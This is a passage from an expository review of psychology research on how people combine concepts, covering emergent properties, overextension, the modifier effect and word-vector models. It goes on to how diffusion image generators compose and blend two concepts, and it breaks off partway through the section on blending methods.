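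The number of emergent properties depends a good deal on what people already think of the parts. For example, raters thought "hypocrite" was true of socialist stockbrokers from both the socialist and the stockbroker point of view, but it was not emergent because each group already thought the other were hypocrites.

A second experiment by Hampton and colleagues paired roles that people in Britain associate with men and with women, such as a car mechanic who reads romantic fiction. Some participants described a man and others a woman, always from the point of view of someone of the same sex. By a rough count, the men were given 19 negative and eight positive emergent properties, while the women were given three negative and 34 positive ones. For example, participants described the male mechanic as "dissatisfied" and "elusive" and the female mechanic as "ambitious" and "broad-minded". The participants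 were imagining these points of view, so the results show what they believed about such people's attitudes.

### Furniture that is also a fruit

Hampton also asked 20 people, one of whom did not finish, to imagine objects that could not exist, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit, a lampshade that is also a book, or a bird that is also a kitchen utensil. They described each object in words or drawings. Across the nine pairs, Hampton counted roughly 220 properties that belonged mainly to one of the two concepts and 170 that belonged mainly to the combination. The fruit furniture grew in a flower pot, the bird ate kitchen rubbish, and a cooking stove that was also a bicycle had steam valves on its handlebars.

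These counts are approximate, because Hampton sorted the properties alone and informally. Participants also had to say how each object would differ from more typical examples of the same categories, which is nearly a request for emergent properties. They would probably not have listed some of the 170 if they had only been asked to describe the objects.

### Which figures can be compared?

Studies use two different denominators. Some measure what share of the properties that are false of both parts become true of the combination. Others measure what share of the properties people list for the combination are new. The second figure can be high even when the first is low, because almost all properties are false of both parts and stay false of the combination. For example, people describing pet birds don't mention that they have no wheels, so having wheels counts only in the first denominator.

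The table keeps the two kinds of figure apart. The percentages in the last column follow from the published counts and averages.

| Combinations | Properties false of both parts that became true of the combination | Properties of the combination that were new |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping categories, such as pet birds (Hampton, 1987 study) | 8% strict, 30% lenient | Not available |
| Rival social groups, such as socialist stockbrokers (Hampton and colleagues) | 35% | 24% |
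| Matching groups, such as a male bricklayer (Hutter and Wood) | Not available | 9% |
| Clashing groups, such as a female bricklayer (Hutter and Wood) | Not available | 19% |
| Impossible objects, such as fruit furniture (Hampton) | Not available | 44% |

Comparisons within one study are the safest because all participants had the same task. Hastie and colleagues found more emergence when the combined groups clashed. Hutter and Wood also found this, but their result was weak.

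The two figures in the middle column are also fairly comparable, since both studies used lists and ratings and started from properties false of both parts. But 8% and 35% are not enough to conclude that social groups are four times as productive, because the 8% counts only properties that passed in both wordings, while Hampton and colleagues merged the two wordings into one score. Merging is stricter than accepting either wording and looser than requiring both, so the fair figure to compare with 35% lies somewhere between 8% and 30%. The gap could be large or quite small. The scales also differed, since participants rated importance in one study and how well a description fitted in the other.

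The impossible objects probably do belong at the top of the last column, but the instructions make the size of their lead uncertain. All the percentages also depend on how the researchers built their lists of properties. In the study of rival groups, half of the lists that supplied the properties came from people describing the combination. A property that someone has already offered for socialist stockbrokers is more likely to be true of them than one picked at random, so none of the percentages gives the chance that an arbitrary property will be emergent.

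### Where do the new properties come from?

Hampton distinguishes two sources of emergent properties. The first is knowledge of familiar instances, such as parrots. He thinks this accounts for most of the emergent properties in the 1987 study. The tents in the experiment with negatives are another example.

The second source is a scenario that people construct when the parts conflict. Someone who has never heard of a pet skunk can imagine one in the living room and realize that it might spray. To solve this problem, which neither part has alone, they can infer a new property: a vet must have removed the skunk's ability to spray.

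The impossible objects show this process most clearly, because nobody has seen one. When combining fruit with furniture, people noticed that fruit rots and furniture is supposed to last. Some made the fruit unusually durable, some made the furniture need regular replacement, and others kept the fruit alive on its vine. One person said that the lampshade book would catch fire and another said it was fireproof, so people who notice the same conflict may resolve it with different properties. Some people also used a part of one object to do a job for the other, such as having the pedals of the bicycle stove supply its heat.

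The two sources, familiar examples and imagined scenarios, do not cover everything. When the students in the study by Hastie and colleagues explained their ratings, some remembered a similar person and some imagined how the person would cope. But others applied a general rule, such as that any woman doing a man's job must have certain qualities, which requires neither a familiar example nor much of a scenario.

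### How quickly do they come to mind?

In *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* (1992), Springer and Murphy found that people confirmed emergent properties more easily than ordinary ones, even when the words appeared extremely rapidly. People judged whether statements such as "peeled apples are white" and "peeled apples are round" were true. Apples are round, peeled or not, so a reader could confirm "round" from the noun alone, while "white" requires both words. If people worked out emergent properties by reasoning from the parts, "white" should have taken longer to confirm than "round".

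This result is hard to reconcile with a simple model in which people look up each word and then combine them. However, it does not show that people can invent new properties instantly, because most people have peeled an apple and may remember the colour.

In *Relevance and Feature Accessibility in Combined Concepts*, Estes and Glucksberg (1999) offer another reason for the speed. They argue that readers assume a speaker says "peeled" for a reason, and therefore attend to whatever peeling changes. To test this, they had 36 students read short stories before judging the statements. In one story, a chef uses peeled apples in a colourful centrepiece, which makes their colour relevant. In another, a couple use them as bowling balls, which makes their shape relevant. The table shows the average response times in this experiment and a second one, which had only 16 students and replaced the stories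 with the word "even", as in "even peeled apples are white".

| What came before the property | Property of the noun ("round") | Emergent property ("white") |
|---|---|---|
| Story that makes the noun's property relevant | 1.98 s | 2.12 s |
| Story that makes the emergent property relevant | 2.22 s | 1.92 s |
| No story, plain statement | 2.14 s | 1.84 s |
| No story, statement beginning with "even" | 2.05 s | 2.12 s |

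The advantage of "white" disappeared or reversed when the context favoured "round". An earlier study by Christina Gagné and Murphy had failed to remove the advantage with context, so the effect may depend on how strongly the context points to one property. Still, these results suggest that people don't always recognise emergent properties quickly, but do so when they already know them and have reason to think of them.

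Combinations of social categories show a different pattern. In *The dynamics of category conjunctions* (2009), Hutter, Crisp and colleagues found that people took longer to form an impression of a female mechanic than of a male mechanic. They first described her using stereotypes of women and mechanics, and emergent properties came later. This fits a two-stage account by Hastie and colleagues, in which people try stereotypes first and reason about the person only when those stereotypes conflict.

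If the later stage takes effort, a distraction should interfere with it. In a second experiment, Hutter and Wood had some of their 157 participants say a random number aloud every second while describing the combination. Among undistracted participants, those who thought of a female bricklayer or male nurse more as an individual than as a group member listed more emergent traits. This link disappeared among distracted participants, and the number of ordinary traits showed no similar pattern. But the distraction did not reliably change the average number of emergent traits, so the evidence for effort is indirect.

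The students who read about peeled apples only had to recognise a property as true, whereas those who described a female mechanic had to produce one. Because the tasks differed, the experiments do not establish that people remember properties faster than they work them out by reasoning, though this is plausible.

### Does low overlap explain the pattern?

Hampton noticed that emergent properties were more common when few members of one category belonged to the other. Pets and birds overlap little, and that pair accounted for four of the 11 emergent properties found under lenient scoring. Vehicles and machines overlap much more, and that pair accounted for only one.

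There is an arithmetical reason to expect this. Call the two categories $A$ and $B$. The share of $A$ that has some property must be at least as large as the share contributed by the members that are also in $B$:

$$P(\text{property}\mid A)\;\ge\;P(B\mid A)\times P(\text{property}\mid A\text{ and }B)$$

Suppose that 90% of vehicles are machines and that 80% of those have some property. Then at least 72% of all vehicles have it, and people would hardly call it false of vehicles. But if only 5% of pets are birds, and 80% of pet birds live in cages, then the birds guarantee only that 4% of pets live in cages. With low overlap, a property can be typical of the combination and still rare in both parts. (The numbers are invented, and the raters in 1987 judged importance, which need not follow how common a property is.)

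The rule also fits the clashing social groups and the impossible objects, which have little or no overlap. Similarly, Wilkenfeld and Ward (2001) found more emergent properties for pairs of dissimilar concepts than for similar ones, and *The friendly enemies*, a University of Alabama thesis, summarises earlier work as showing more emergence for atypical combinations than for typical ones. But dissimilarity is different from low overlap, since violins and cellos are very similar even though nothing is both.

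Low overlap doesn't fully explain when new properties appear. Sports and games overlap heavily, but they supplied one of the three properties that passed the strict test. Hardly anyone is both thorough and haphazard, yet Hampson's clashing traits produced no emergent behaviours. Hampton suggests that people readily infer traits to explain someone's unusual position in life, but do not invent unusual behaviour to explain a mixture of traits. If so, whether new properties appear depends on whether a conflict calls for a kind of explanation that people are used to giving.

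The same difficulty arises with social groups in the study of socialist stockbrokers. All four pairs were unusual, but the Oxford graduate in the factory accounted for nine of the 22 emergent properties and the rugby player who knits for only two. Both of those came from the rugby player's point of view, and none from that of the man who knits. The overlap between two groups does not change with the observer, so it cannot explain that difference. *Social Identity Complexity Moderates the Valence and Emergence of Intersectional Stereotypes* likewise found that people gave more emergent traits to targets who shared fewer identities with them.

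Very strange combinations may gain fewer properties. In *Strong Flying Women and Weak Invisible Men*, Upal (2014) asked people to list properties of five people with superhuman powers, then removed any property that other people had listed for an ordinary person or for a superhero with the same power. Nobody has any of these powers, so the overlap is zero for all five. The number of emergent properties still varied, from ten for a man who can walk through walls to two for a person who can see through them. The counts are rough, because two of the eight properties for an invisible person ("has emotions" and "is lonely") also appear in the lists for the parts.

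Upal suspects that people found some powers easier to justify than others. A man who walks through walls could be a ghost, and once people think of a ghost, they can add that he is dead. Seeing through walls has no such obvious explanation, though a few people suggested that the person was a scientist. There is a faint parallel in Hampton's impossible objects, where the hardest pair to imagine, a food flavouring that is also a tool, is the only one for which he lists no connection between the parts. Upal did not ask how plausible people found each concept, so it remains uncertain whether a lack of explanations limited the new properties.

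## How much can be predicted from the parts alone?

Even when a combination gains new properties, most of what people believe about it comes from its parts. A pet fish, for example, still has gills and needs water. Psychologists have tried to predict from the parts whether an item belongs to the combination, which properties carry over, how sensible a phrase sounds and what kind of meaning readers give it. Their success varies a great deal across these four tasks.

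### Why chess is a sport that is a game

People sometimes accept an activity as one of the "sports which are games" after saying it is not a sport or not a game, which they should not do if the phrase simply means the overlap of the two categories. In the 1980s, Hampton asked 36 people which of 43 recreational activities were sports, and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people decided which activities were sports which are games. They included 25% of the games they had said were not sports, and 54% of the sports they had said were not games. For example, most people who had called chess a typical game but not a sport later accepted it as a sport which is a game (Hampton, 1996, *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories*).

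Psychologists call this overextension. People made the opposite mistake much less often, leaving out only 11% of the activities they had accepted as both, so carelessness does not explain overextension. It also occurs with other kinds of phrase. People seldom call a horse a vehicle, but they often call it a vehicle that is not a machine. In a study by Martin Jönsson, people watched a video of a man smoking while walking. All agreed that he was smoking and 39% that he was walking, but 70% agreed that he was "smoking and walking", which is almost exactly the average of the other two figures.

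Hampton explains overextension with a composite prototype model, in which people pool the properties of both concepts and judge whether an item has enough of them. Suppose that a sport needs at least two of three properties (exercise, training and playing outdoors), and that a game needs at least two of another three (rules, competition and fun). These lists are invented to illustrate Hampton's arithmetic. Chess has all three game properties but only one sport property, training, so it doesn't count as a sport. If the same two-thirds threshold applies to the pool, four of the six properties should be enough. Chess has four, so it counts as a sport that is also a game.

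The full model gives each property a weight, which starts as the average of its weights in the two parts. The combination must keep any property that is necessary for one of the parts, and must drop any property of one part that is impossible for the other. Fish cannot be affectionate, so pet fish are not affectionate even though pets usually are. People then remove other clashes and add what they know about familiar examples.

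The word "chess" might change its meaning between questions, suggesting a quiet evening at home when the question is about sport and a tournament when the question is about sports which are games. Hampton therefore replaced words with pictures, which stay the same whatever the question. Some were coloured shapes partway between an A and an H, and others were cartoon faces. People overextended both, but the faces more. They also accepted a face with a doubtful smile as a "happy adult" more readily when it was a very typical adult face. Nobody would expect a blue letter A to have emergent properties, so overextension does not seem to depend on them.

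Because people are inconsistent in such an orderly way, a simple formula can describe their answers. For pairs such as pets and birds, Hampton predicted an item's average membership rating in the combination, $M_{AB}$, from its average ratings in the two parts:

$$M_{AB}=b_0+b_1M_A+b_2M_B+b_3M_AM_B$$

The last term lets the effect of one rating depend on the other. On average, formulas of this kind explained 93% of the variance in average ratings between items.

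The 93% shows how closely ratings of the whole follow ratings of the parts once both have been collected, which is different from the accuracy of a forecast. To use the formula, someone must already know how good an example of a sport chess is, and how good an example of a game. They must also know the weights (the values of $b$), which Hampton estimated from ratings of the combination itself. One concept often counts for more than the other, and the wording also matters, since people do not treat "weapons which are tools" as quite the same category as "tools which are weapons". The figure also describes average ratings, and individual answers can vary. In later research by Hampton and colleagues, people who sorted mostly borderline items on two occasions gave the same answer for only about 80% of them.

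Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo have modelled the same ratings with quantum probability, which physicists developed for particles whose state is not settled until someone measures it. In this account, a concept's content is not settled until the concept is used in a context. Under ordinary probability, "A and B" cannot be more likely than A alone, but the quantum version can model people's judgements that it is.

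Hampton (2014), in *Conceptual combination*, welcomes the emphasis on context but has doubts about the data. He objects that Aerts and colleagues treat typicality and membership as one quantity, although a penguin is fully a bird without being a typical one. Each average in the data also came from only ten people, a weak basis for such precise mathematics. Hampton thinks the two accounts are compatible if someone connects the quantum model's parameters to properties psychologists can measure. Without that connection, it is hard to see how the model would predict ratings for a new pair of concepts.

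### Do baby ducks have webbed feet?

Predicting properties is a different task from predicting membership. In 2007, Andrew Connolly, Jerry Fodor and colleagues found that adding a modifier makes people less sure of properties that seem unrelated to it. This finding, known as the modifier effect, conflicts with the selective modification model. According to that model, people should be about as sure that Chinese apples are sweet as they are that apples are sweet, because "Chinese" changes only the origin.

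Jönsson and Hampton (2011), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with 29 students, who rated from 1 to 10 how likely sentences were to be true. The table gives the average ratings for 40 sets of sentences, with one set as an example.

| Kind of sentence | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| No modifier ("Ducks have webbed feet") | 8.36 | 8.31 |
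| Typical modifier ("Quacking ducks…") | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Unusual modifier ("Baby ducks…") | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two unusual modifiers ("Baby Peruvian ducks…") | 6.48 | 6.27 |

The drop for quacking ducks is odd, since ducks quack anyway. To find out what people were thinking, Jönsson and Hampton showed another 40 students the plain and modified sentences side by side and let them call the two equally likely. The students did so for 69% of the pairs with a typical modifier and about 60% of those with an unusual one. When they did see a difference, they usually judged the plain sentence more likely.

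The students then explained these choices. In 45% of the explanations for preferring the plain sentence, they objected to the other sentence's wording. One student wrote that all penguins are flightless, so singling out flightless penguins was pointless. This objection gives no reason to doubt where penguins live. In 14% of the explanations, students were unsure about an unfamiliar group, such as Brazilian doves, which might be black for all they knew.

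Another 19% drew on knowledge of the world, and these explanations matter most for predicting the properties of a combination. Connolly and colleagues had chosen unusual modifiers that should not affect the property in question, but the students found connections anyway. They reasoned that edible catfish have probably lost their whiskers by the time anyone eats them, and that bitter nectarines are probably unripe and therefore less juicy. Researchers can overlook such connections even when they are trying to avoid them, so a list of "irrelevant" modifiers is not a safe guide to which properties will stay the same.

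Still, assuming that a property carries over is a reasonable first guess. With unusual modifiers, the properties people rated most likely for the plain noun also tended to be rated most likely for the modified one. The correlations were only about .4, but noise in the ratings limited how high they could be. With typical modifiers, the correlation was .26 and not reliable.

It is unclear why unusual modifiers lower the ratings more than typical ones. Selective modification would give colour the same extra weight in "red apple" and "blue apple", so it predicts no difference. Jönsson and Hampton suggest that people may trust a property less when the new concept seems unlike the old one, or when they cannot remember an example. People may even doubt that the phrase is literal, since poison oak, for example, is not an oak. Jönsson and Hampton later found with Alessia Passanisi that the effect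 was just as strong for statements such as "jungle ravens are birds" when the sentences had no helpful context.

### Predicting whether a phrase makes sense

Asking people to list and rate properties is slow. Word vectors offer a way to represent concepts using text alone. A word's vector is a list of numbers based on how often other words appear near it. Günther and Marelli (2016), in *Understanding Karma Police*, give a small example. Suppose that "moon" occurs next to "sky" twice, "night" five times and "shine" three times, while "sun" occurs next to them three times, once and five times. The vectors are then (2, 5, 3) and (3, 1, 5). The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, is:

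$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

With counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For "moon" and "sun", it is .71. Günther and Marelli built their actual vectors from about 2.8 billion words of text and reduced each to 300 numbers.

To combine two nouns, they treated the modifier as something that acts on the head:

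$$c = M\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the head's vector, $c$ is the vector for the whole phrase and $M$ is a grid of numbers for the modifier. A program learns the grid for "moon" by comparing the head's vector with the phrase's vector in examples such as "moon landing" and "moon walk". It can then apply the grid to "colonist", even if "moon colonist" never occurs in the text. As in the CARIN model, earlier phrases with the same modifier guide the interpretation of a new one, so strictly speaking the prediction uses more than the two words.

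Günther and Marelli used the results to predict how meaningful people found 1,699 noun pairs. About half were pairs that people use, such as "bike pants", and the rest were reversed pairs, such as "pants bike". People gave higher ratings when the phrase's vector stayed close to the head's, as with "orange juice" and "golf shirt", and lower ones when it did not, as with "milk mouse" and "pie moon". Ratings were highest when the modifier was at a moderate distance from the phrase's meaning, because readers cannot tell what a modifier contributes if it is too far away, and one that is too close, as in "water lake", adds nothing.

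The final model explained 67% of the variance in the ratings. The vectors account for only part of this, because the model also used word length, how often the two nouns occur together and a separate adjustment for each noun. Günther and Marelli calculated the figure on the same ratings they used to fit the model, so predictions for new pairs would probably be less accurate. A high rating also doesn't show what a phrase means, so "moon colonist" could be rated as sensible without indicating whether the colonist comes from the moon or is going there.

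### Predicting the kind of meaning

Beth Levin, Lelia Glass and Dan Jurafsky (2019) came closer to predicting the meanings themselves. When a compound names an artefact, something people make for a purpose, they expect the modifier to concern how someone uses or makes it. When it names a natural kind, something that exists without people, such as a bean, they expect the modifier to describe something more inherent, such as its colour or where it grows. Li, Carlson and Potts, in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, report that the experiments found people's interpretations of new compounds to be highly predictable from whether the nouns name artefacts or natural kinds, though not fully compositional.

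Predicting a combination's meaning from its parts is useful because it requires little information. A reader who has never heard of a "stew skillet" can guess that it is a skillet for stew, since a skillet is a tool. But the guess leaves out many details that someone drawing the skillet would need to decide, such as how deep it is and whether it has a lid.

Readers can also interpret compounds more freely than this regularity suggests. Günther and Marelli cite the linguist Ray Jackendoff's example of a "dog house", which could be a house where dogs live, a house shaped like a dog or a house built out of dogs. Most people choose the first because they know about kennels. Similarly, wind drives a windmill, but in a different world the word could mean a mill that produces wind, as a flour mill produces flour.

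People disagree about how the words in a compound relate, even when they are trying to be systematic. *A Taxonomy, Dataset, and Classifier for Automatic Noun Compound Interpretation* (Tratz and Hovy, 2010) lists low agreement between human annotators as one of the obstacles to interpreting compounds automatically. Researchers also disagree about how many relations there are. Some of this disagreement may come from the labels, since two people can picture the same kennel and still disagree over whether "dog house" expresses a location or a purpose.

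That excuse does not apply to the impossible objects in Hampton's study, where people described quite different things. Asked for a piece of furniture that is also a fruit, one person chose an orange as an easy chair, another a banana as a bench and another a pumpkin as a pouffe. Asked for a bird that is also a kitchen utensil, one person proposed a woodpecker trained to whisk eggs, which they said would need no electricity but would be unhygienic. A woodpecker suits this job because it already moves its head rapidly, but the words "bird" and "kitchen utensil" are not enough to identify it.

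These choices seem to affect the quality of the result. In a later study, Hampton, Diane Lewis and Zachary Estes asked 32 people to combine incompatible categories, and two judges scored the solutions from 1 to 10. When both categories were broad, such as fruit and vehicle, solutions averaged 6.3 if the person had settled on a particular kind of thing for at least one category, and 4.3 if not. The comparison is rough because only 13 of the 64 solutions were in the lower-scoring group and people chose for themselves whether to be specific. Still, it suggests that a good solution often depends on a choice that the phrase leaves open. Even people who notice the same problem can disagree, as they did over whether a lampshade that is also a book would burn or be fireproof.

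### Do prototypes combine at all?

Fodor and Lepore hold that none of this variety belongs to the meaning of the phrases. They deny that concepts are prototypes because prototypes fail to combine compositionally in cases such as "pet fish", though people may have prototypes and use them for other purposes.

In Fodor's much sparser alternative, the concept of an apple is a mental symbol that stands for apples and contains no information about what they are usually like. Combining it with "blue" picks out the things that are both blue and apples. People can be certain only that these things are blue apples and of whatever follows logically, such as that they are not red and not pears. If people also expect blue apples to be round, they have worked that out afterwards. Connolly and colleagues saw the modifier effect as support for this view. They argued that if people automatically gave baby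 ducks all the typical properties of ducks, the ratings should not fall.

Jönsson and Hampton reply that people start from the prototype and revise it when they have a reason to. They point out that most of their students judged the plain and modified sentences equally likely. The size of the drop in ratings also depended on whether the modifier was typical, and Fodor's symbol contains no information about what is typical. They accept that ratings would not fall if people always carried every property over unchanged. They also accept that Connolly and colleagues can explain the results by having people combine bare symbols first and reason about typical properties later, but object that this only postpones the difficult part.

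In the selective modification model, properties carry over unchanged by default, but only if the phrase is new and the modifier is compatible with the rest of the concept. "Cooking apple" is not a new phrase, because people in Britain already know that cooking apples are large and sour. In "glass apple", the modifier is incompatible with the rest of the concept, because a glass apple has no peel and nobody can bite into it.

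Research on invented products gives some support to the idea that people pool properties first and revise them later. Hampton and colleagues asked people to imagine hybrids such as a pillow that is also a telephone. People's first attempts tended to add the properties of one object to those of the other. When the objects were dissimilar enough, second attempts made the parts work together. For example, the telephone played soothing sounds to help its owner sleep, or the pillow moved gently to signal a call. However, these people were asked to be inventive, and people may not follow the same order when they interpret ordinary phrases.

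In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson propose replacing strict compositionality with a weaker principle, that a complex concept's parts, the way they combine, and general knowledge together fully determine its content. This principle fits the evidence well, but perhaps too easily, because general knowledge has no obvious limit. If a prediction fails, a defender can always say that people used different knowledge. The principle is testable only if someone specifies in advance which knowledge people will use.

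Fodor could accept this principle as an account of how people think about blue apples and still deny that it describes the concept. That disagreement matters less for predicting what people will expect of a blue apple than it does in philosophy. Both sides agree that people use knowledge from outside the two concepts, and that people cannot work out from the words and grammar alone that pet birds talk.

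### No peeking

Using knowledge of parrots to predict that the birds talk is unfair, because it amounts to looking up the answer. The psychologist Lance Rips calls the rule against this the "no peeking principle". Researchers studying how people combine concepts should use unfamiliar combinations, so that nobody can rely on knowledge of familiar examples.

The principle, applied strictly, rules out much of the evidence about emergent properties in everyday categories, since Hampton attributes most of those properties to familiar examples. It also makes the modifier effect harder to study. A researcher can invent an unusual combination that nobody has met, such as giant Namibian zebras, but anyone who knows zebras already knows striped zebras. The smaller drop for typical modifiers could therefore occur only because people were recalling familiar examples instead of working from the parts.

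Günther and Marelli's reversed pairs come closer to meeting the standard. Hardly anyone will have read about a pants bike, and the program did not train on any of the pairs whose ratings it had to predict. But people can still use what they know about other things when a phrase is new to them. The students who worked out that bitter nectarines are less juicy may have been reasoning from unripe fruit in general. Rips's principle excludes knowledge of the combination's actual members but allows this kind of inference.

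The principle is a rule for experiments, and a forecaster has no reason to follow it. If examples of a combination exist, the forecaster can learn its properties by looking at them. Combinations with no known examples are harder, because the forecaster has to reason as the participants in these experiments did.

### Ratings, meanings and single properties

A formula can predict ratings very well and still miss properties that are new to a combination. In his 1987 study, Hampton predicted how important each property was for a combination from its importance for the two parts. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at about .8 on average, and the ratings were only reliable to about .85, so there was little room for improvement. But neither "talks" nor "has wheels" is important for pets in general or birds in general. If both properties have the same low rating for pets and the same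 low rating for birds, any formula that uses only those ratings must give them the same score for pet birds, even though only "talks" is true of them.

The correlation stays high because few properties are like "talks". Only three of the 174 properties were emergent under Hampton's strict scoring, so someone who predicted none would have been right about the other 171.

Knowing the likely kind of meaning also helps a reader decide which background knowledge is relevant. A reader who decides that a stew skillet is for cooking stew can reasonably think about liquids, heat and long cooking times, and suspect that the skillet is deep. The reader infers the depth from knowledge about stew, which the relation "used for" does not contain, and another reader might instead picture a wide, shallow pan for browning the meat.

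Predicting a specific new property requires either a known example or a guess about how people will resolve a problem. For the pet skunk, a forecaster could list surgery, genetic engineering, a pen in the garden or a very tolerant owner. Hampton mentions the first two. He did not measure how often such a list contains the property that people actually give, so his studies provide no success rate to compare with the 93% for membership.

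## Why would findings about people apply to generative models?

A person who hears about a pet skunk can imagine it in the living room, foresee the smell and think of a vet. An image generator instead typically starts with random noise and changes it a little at a time until a picture appears. The pictures can still surprise people in ways that resemble emergent and cancelled properties, but similar results can have different causes. How far the human findings apply depends partly on how these systems combine two concepts in one picture.

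### From two words to one picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds noise to a large collection of captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to remove the noise, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and uses the prompt in place of a caption.

Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the process for Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model from 2022. For a prompt such as "striped apple", it works roughly like this:

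1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The encoder learned from pictures paired with captions, so the numbers reflect which words go with which kinds of picture.
2. The program generates random noise in a compressed version of the image. A number called the seed fixes the noise.
3. The network estimates the noise and removes some of it, then repeats this for a set number of steps (25 in the study). At every step, layers known as cross-attention let the prompt influence the image.
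4. A decoder expands the compressed image into pixels.

Early steps set the overall shape and layout, and later ones fill in the details. Pictures made from the same seed start from the same noise, so they often share a pose or colours even when their prompts differ. Newer models vary the design. FLUX, for example, replaces the older type of network with a transformer, as Chen, Cho and colleagues (2025) note in *Imagine for Me*.

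None of these steps combines "striped" with "apple" the way selective modification does. The two words together influence how the network removes noise, and the result may be a striped apple or an apple on a striped cloth, depending on what the network has learned.

### Why the result is not a copy

It is not obvious why a diffusion model should produce anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that a network that learned its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, the network has to estimate the direction in which to change the noisy picture. For a noisy picture $x$ and a training set $D$, the ideal direction is:

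$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y\in D}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y-x\big)\,W_t(y\mid x)$$

Here $y$ is a training picture, $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the noise disappears, and $W_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y$. Every training picture pulls $x$ towards itself, more strongly as $x$ comes to resemble it. One picture's pull soon outweighs the others, and the process ends with a copy of that picture.

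Real networks usefully fall short of this ideal. In the convolutional networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied, each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood, and much the same rule applies everywhere in the picture, so one region can move towards a patch of one training picture while a distant region moves towards a patch of another. In their simplest example, the training set contains one black picture and one white one. With neighbourhoods of three by three pixels, the theory allows a vast number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood.

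Given the same starting noise, the theory closely predicted individual outputs of trained networks. The median $r^2$ (1 is a perfect match) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each of four image collections. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the same explanation.

The theory also explains why networks trained on pictures of clothes made the familiar mistake of producing trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the generation process, each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels across, so one region can turn into a sleeve however many sleeves there are elsewhere.

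These networks were small and took no written prompts. Many larger models also use attention layers, which let distant regions affect each other. For one model with attention, the median match fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Patches still seem to matter in that model, but they do not explain how it makes objects coherent.

### When do unseen pairs succeed?

A mosaic of patches can be new without matching what was requested. A model needs compositional generalization to draw a requested pair of concepts that did not appear together in training. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) defines this as matching the correct distribution of images for a wider set of combinations than the training set covers.

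An early controlled study came from Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained models on simple shapes that varied in shape, colour and size, leaving out some combinations. The models first learned to draw combinations that differed from the training pictures in one property. Small blue triangles, which differed in two, came later and quite suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this with a toy formula. If a model has a chance $p$ of learning each ability at every step, the chance that it has learned all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is:

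$$P(n)=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p=0.05$ and $t=20$, the chance is 64% for one ability and 26% for three. The suddenness comes partly from the scoring, because Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size. They compare their method to research on mice and fruit flies, and warn against applying the results directly to large models.

More recent evidence suggests that the variety of combinations in training matters more than the number of pictures. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 15,000 pictures of coloured shapes each time. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, the models correctly drew about 40% of the shape-colour pairs missing from training. With four colours, accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was 100%.

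Other pairs of properties combined less reliably. When the request specified a shape and a number of objects, the models got the shape right only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the combinations. In most of these pictures the objects touched and merged. When Sethi and colleagues asked one model for a position outside its training range, it missed the position every time and drew the right shape in only 32% of cases. The requested shapes were ordinary, so an unusual request can also cause errors in its ordinary parts.

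Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, offers a theory of when unseen combinations work. In the simplest case, each request controls its own part of the picture:

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_k)=p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

The request $c_j$ affects only the pixels in $M_j$, and no request affects the remaining pixels. Bradley tested the idea on models that place objects at requested locations, trained on pictures with one to three objects. A model given the locations on a grid could sometimes place seven objects, and each region of its pictures responded mainly to nearby requests. A model given the same locations as a list failed with more than three objects. When Bradley forced the list model to respond locally, it could place up to nine.

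Most prompts do not divide a picture so neatly, since "watercolour" affects every pixel of a watercolour cat. Bradley therefore extends the theory to a model's internal features, where style and animal might be separate even if they mix in the image. In the image generator SDXL, two prompts for different kinds of concept, such as an animal and an art style, produced less similar internal activity than two for the same kind. That difference may help the model combine a style with an animal, but not several animals with each other. Bradley found that SDXL rarely put a horse, a dog and a cat where the prompt placed them.

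SDXL's training data are secret, so nobody outside its developer can be sure which combinations are new to it. Bradley also examined a model whose training data are known, and it could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick although its training set contained no such scene. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also presents evidence that trained models already encode unseen combinations of familiar parts. Bradley still considers it an open question whether local mechanisms explain the behaviour of large models.

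This theory has trouble explaining emergent properties. If every pixel depends on at most one request, no pixel can depend on both "peeled" and "apple", so the apple cannot turn white. The version with internal features can explain such properties more easily. "Peeled" might set a feature for missing skin and "apple" one for the kind of fruit, and the network might then produce white flesh if it had learned what lies under the skin. *Learning by Analogy* offers a related criticism of theories in which concepts interact only by adding up their pixel values. So far, the theory is more useful for predicting when a model's output keeps the properties of the parts than when it gains new ones.

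### Blending a lion with a cat

Olearo and colleagues studied a harder task than putting two things in one picture. They wanted Stable Diffusion to merge two concepts into a single object, and compared four ways of doing it without further training:

- Averaging converts both prompts to numbers and uses the midpoint, $0.5\,p_1+0.5\,p_2$.
- Switching uses one prompt for the early steps and the other for the rest.
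- Alternating changes the prompt at every step.
- Splitting feeds one prompt to the first part of the network and the other to the last part.

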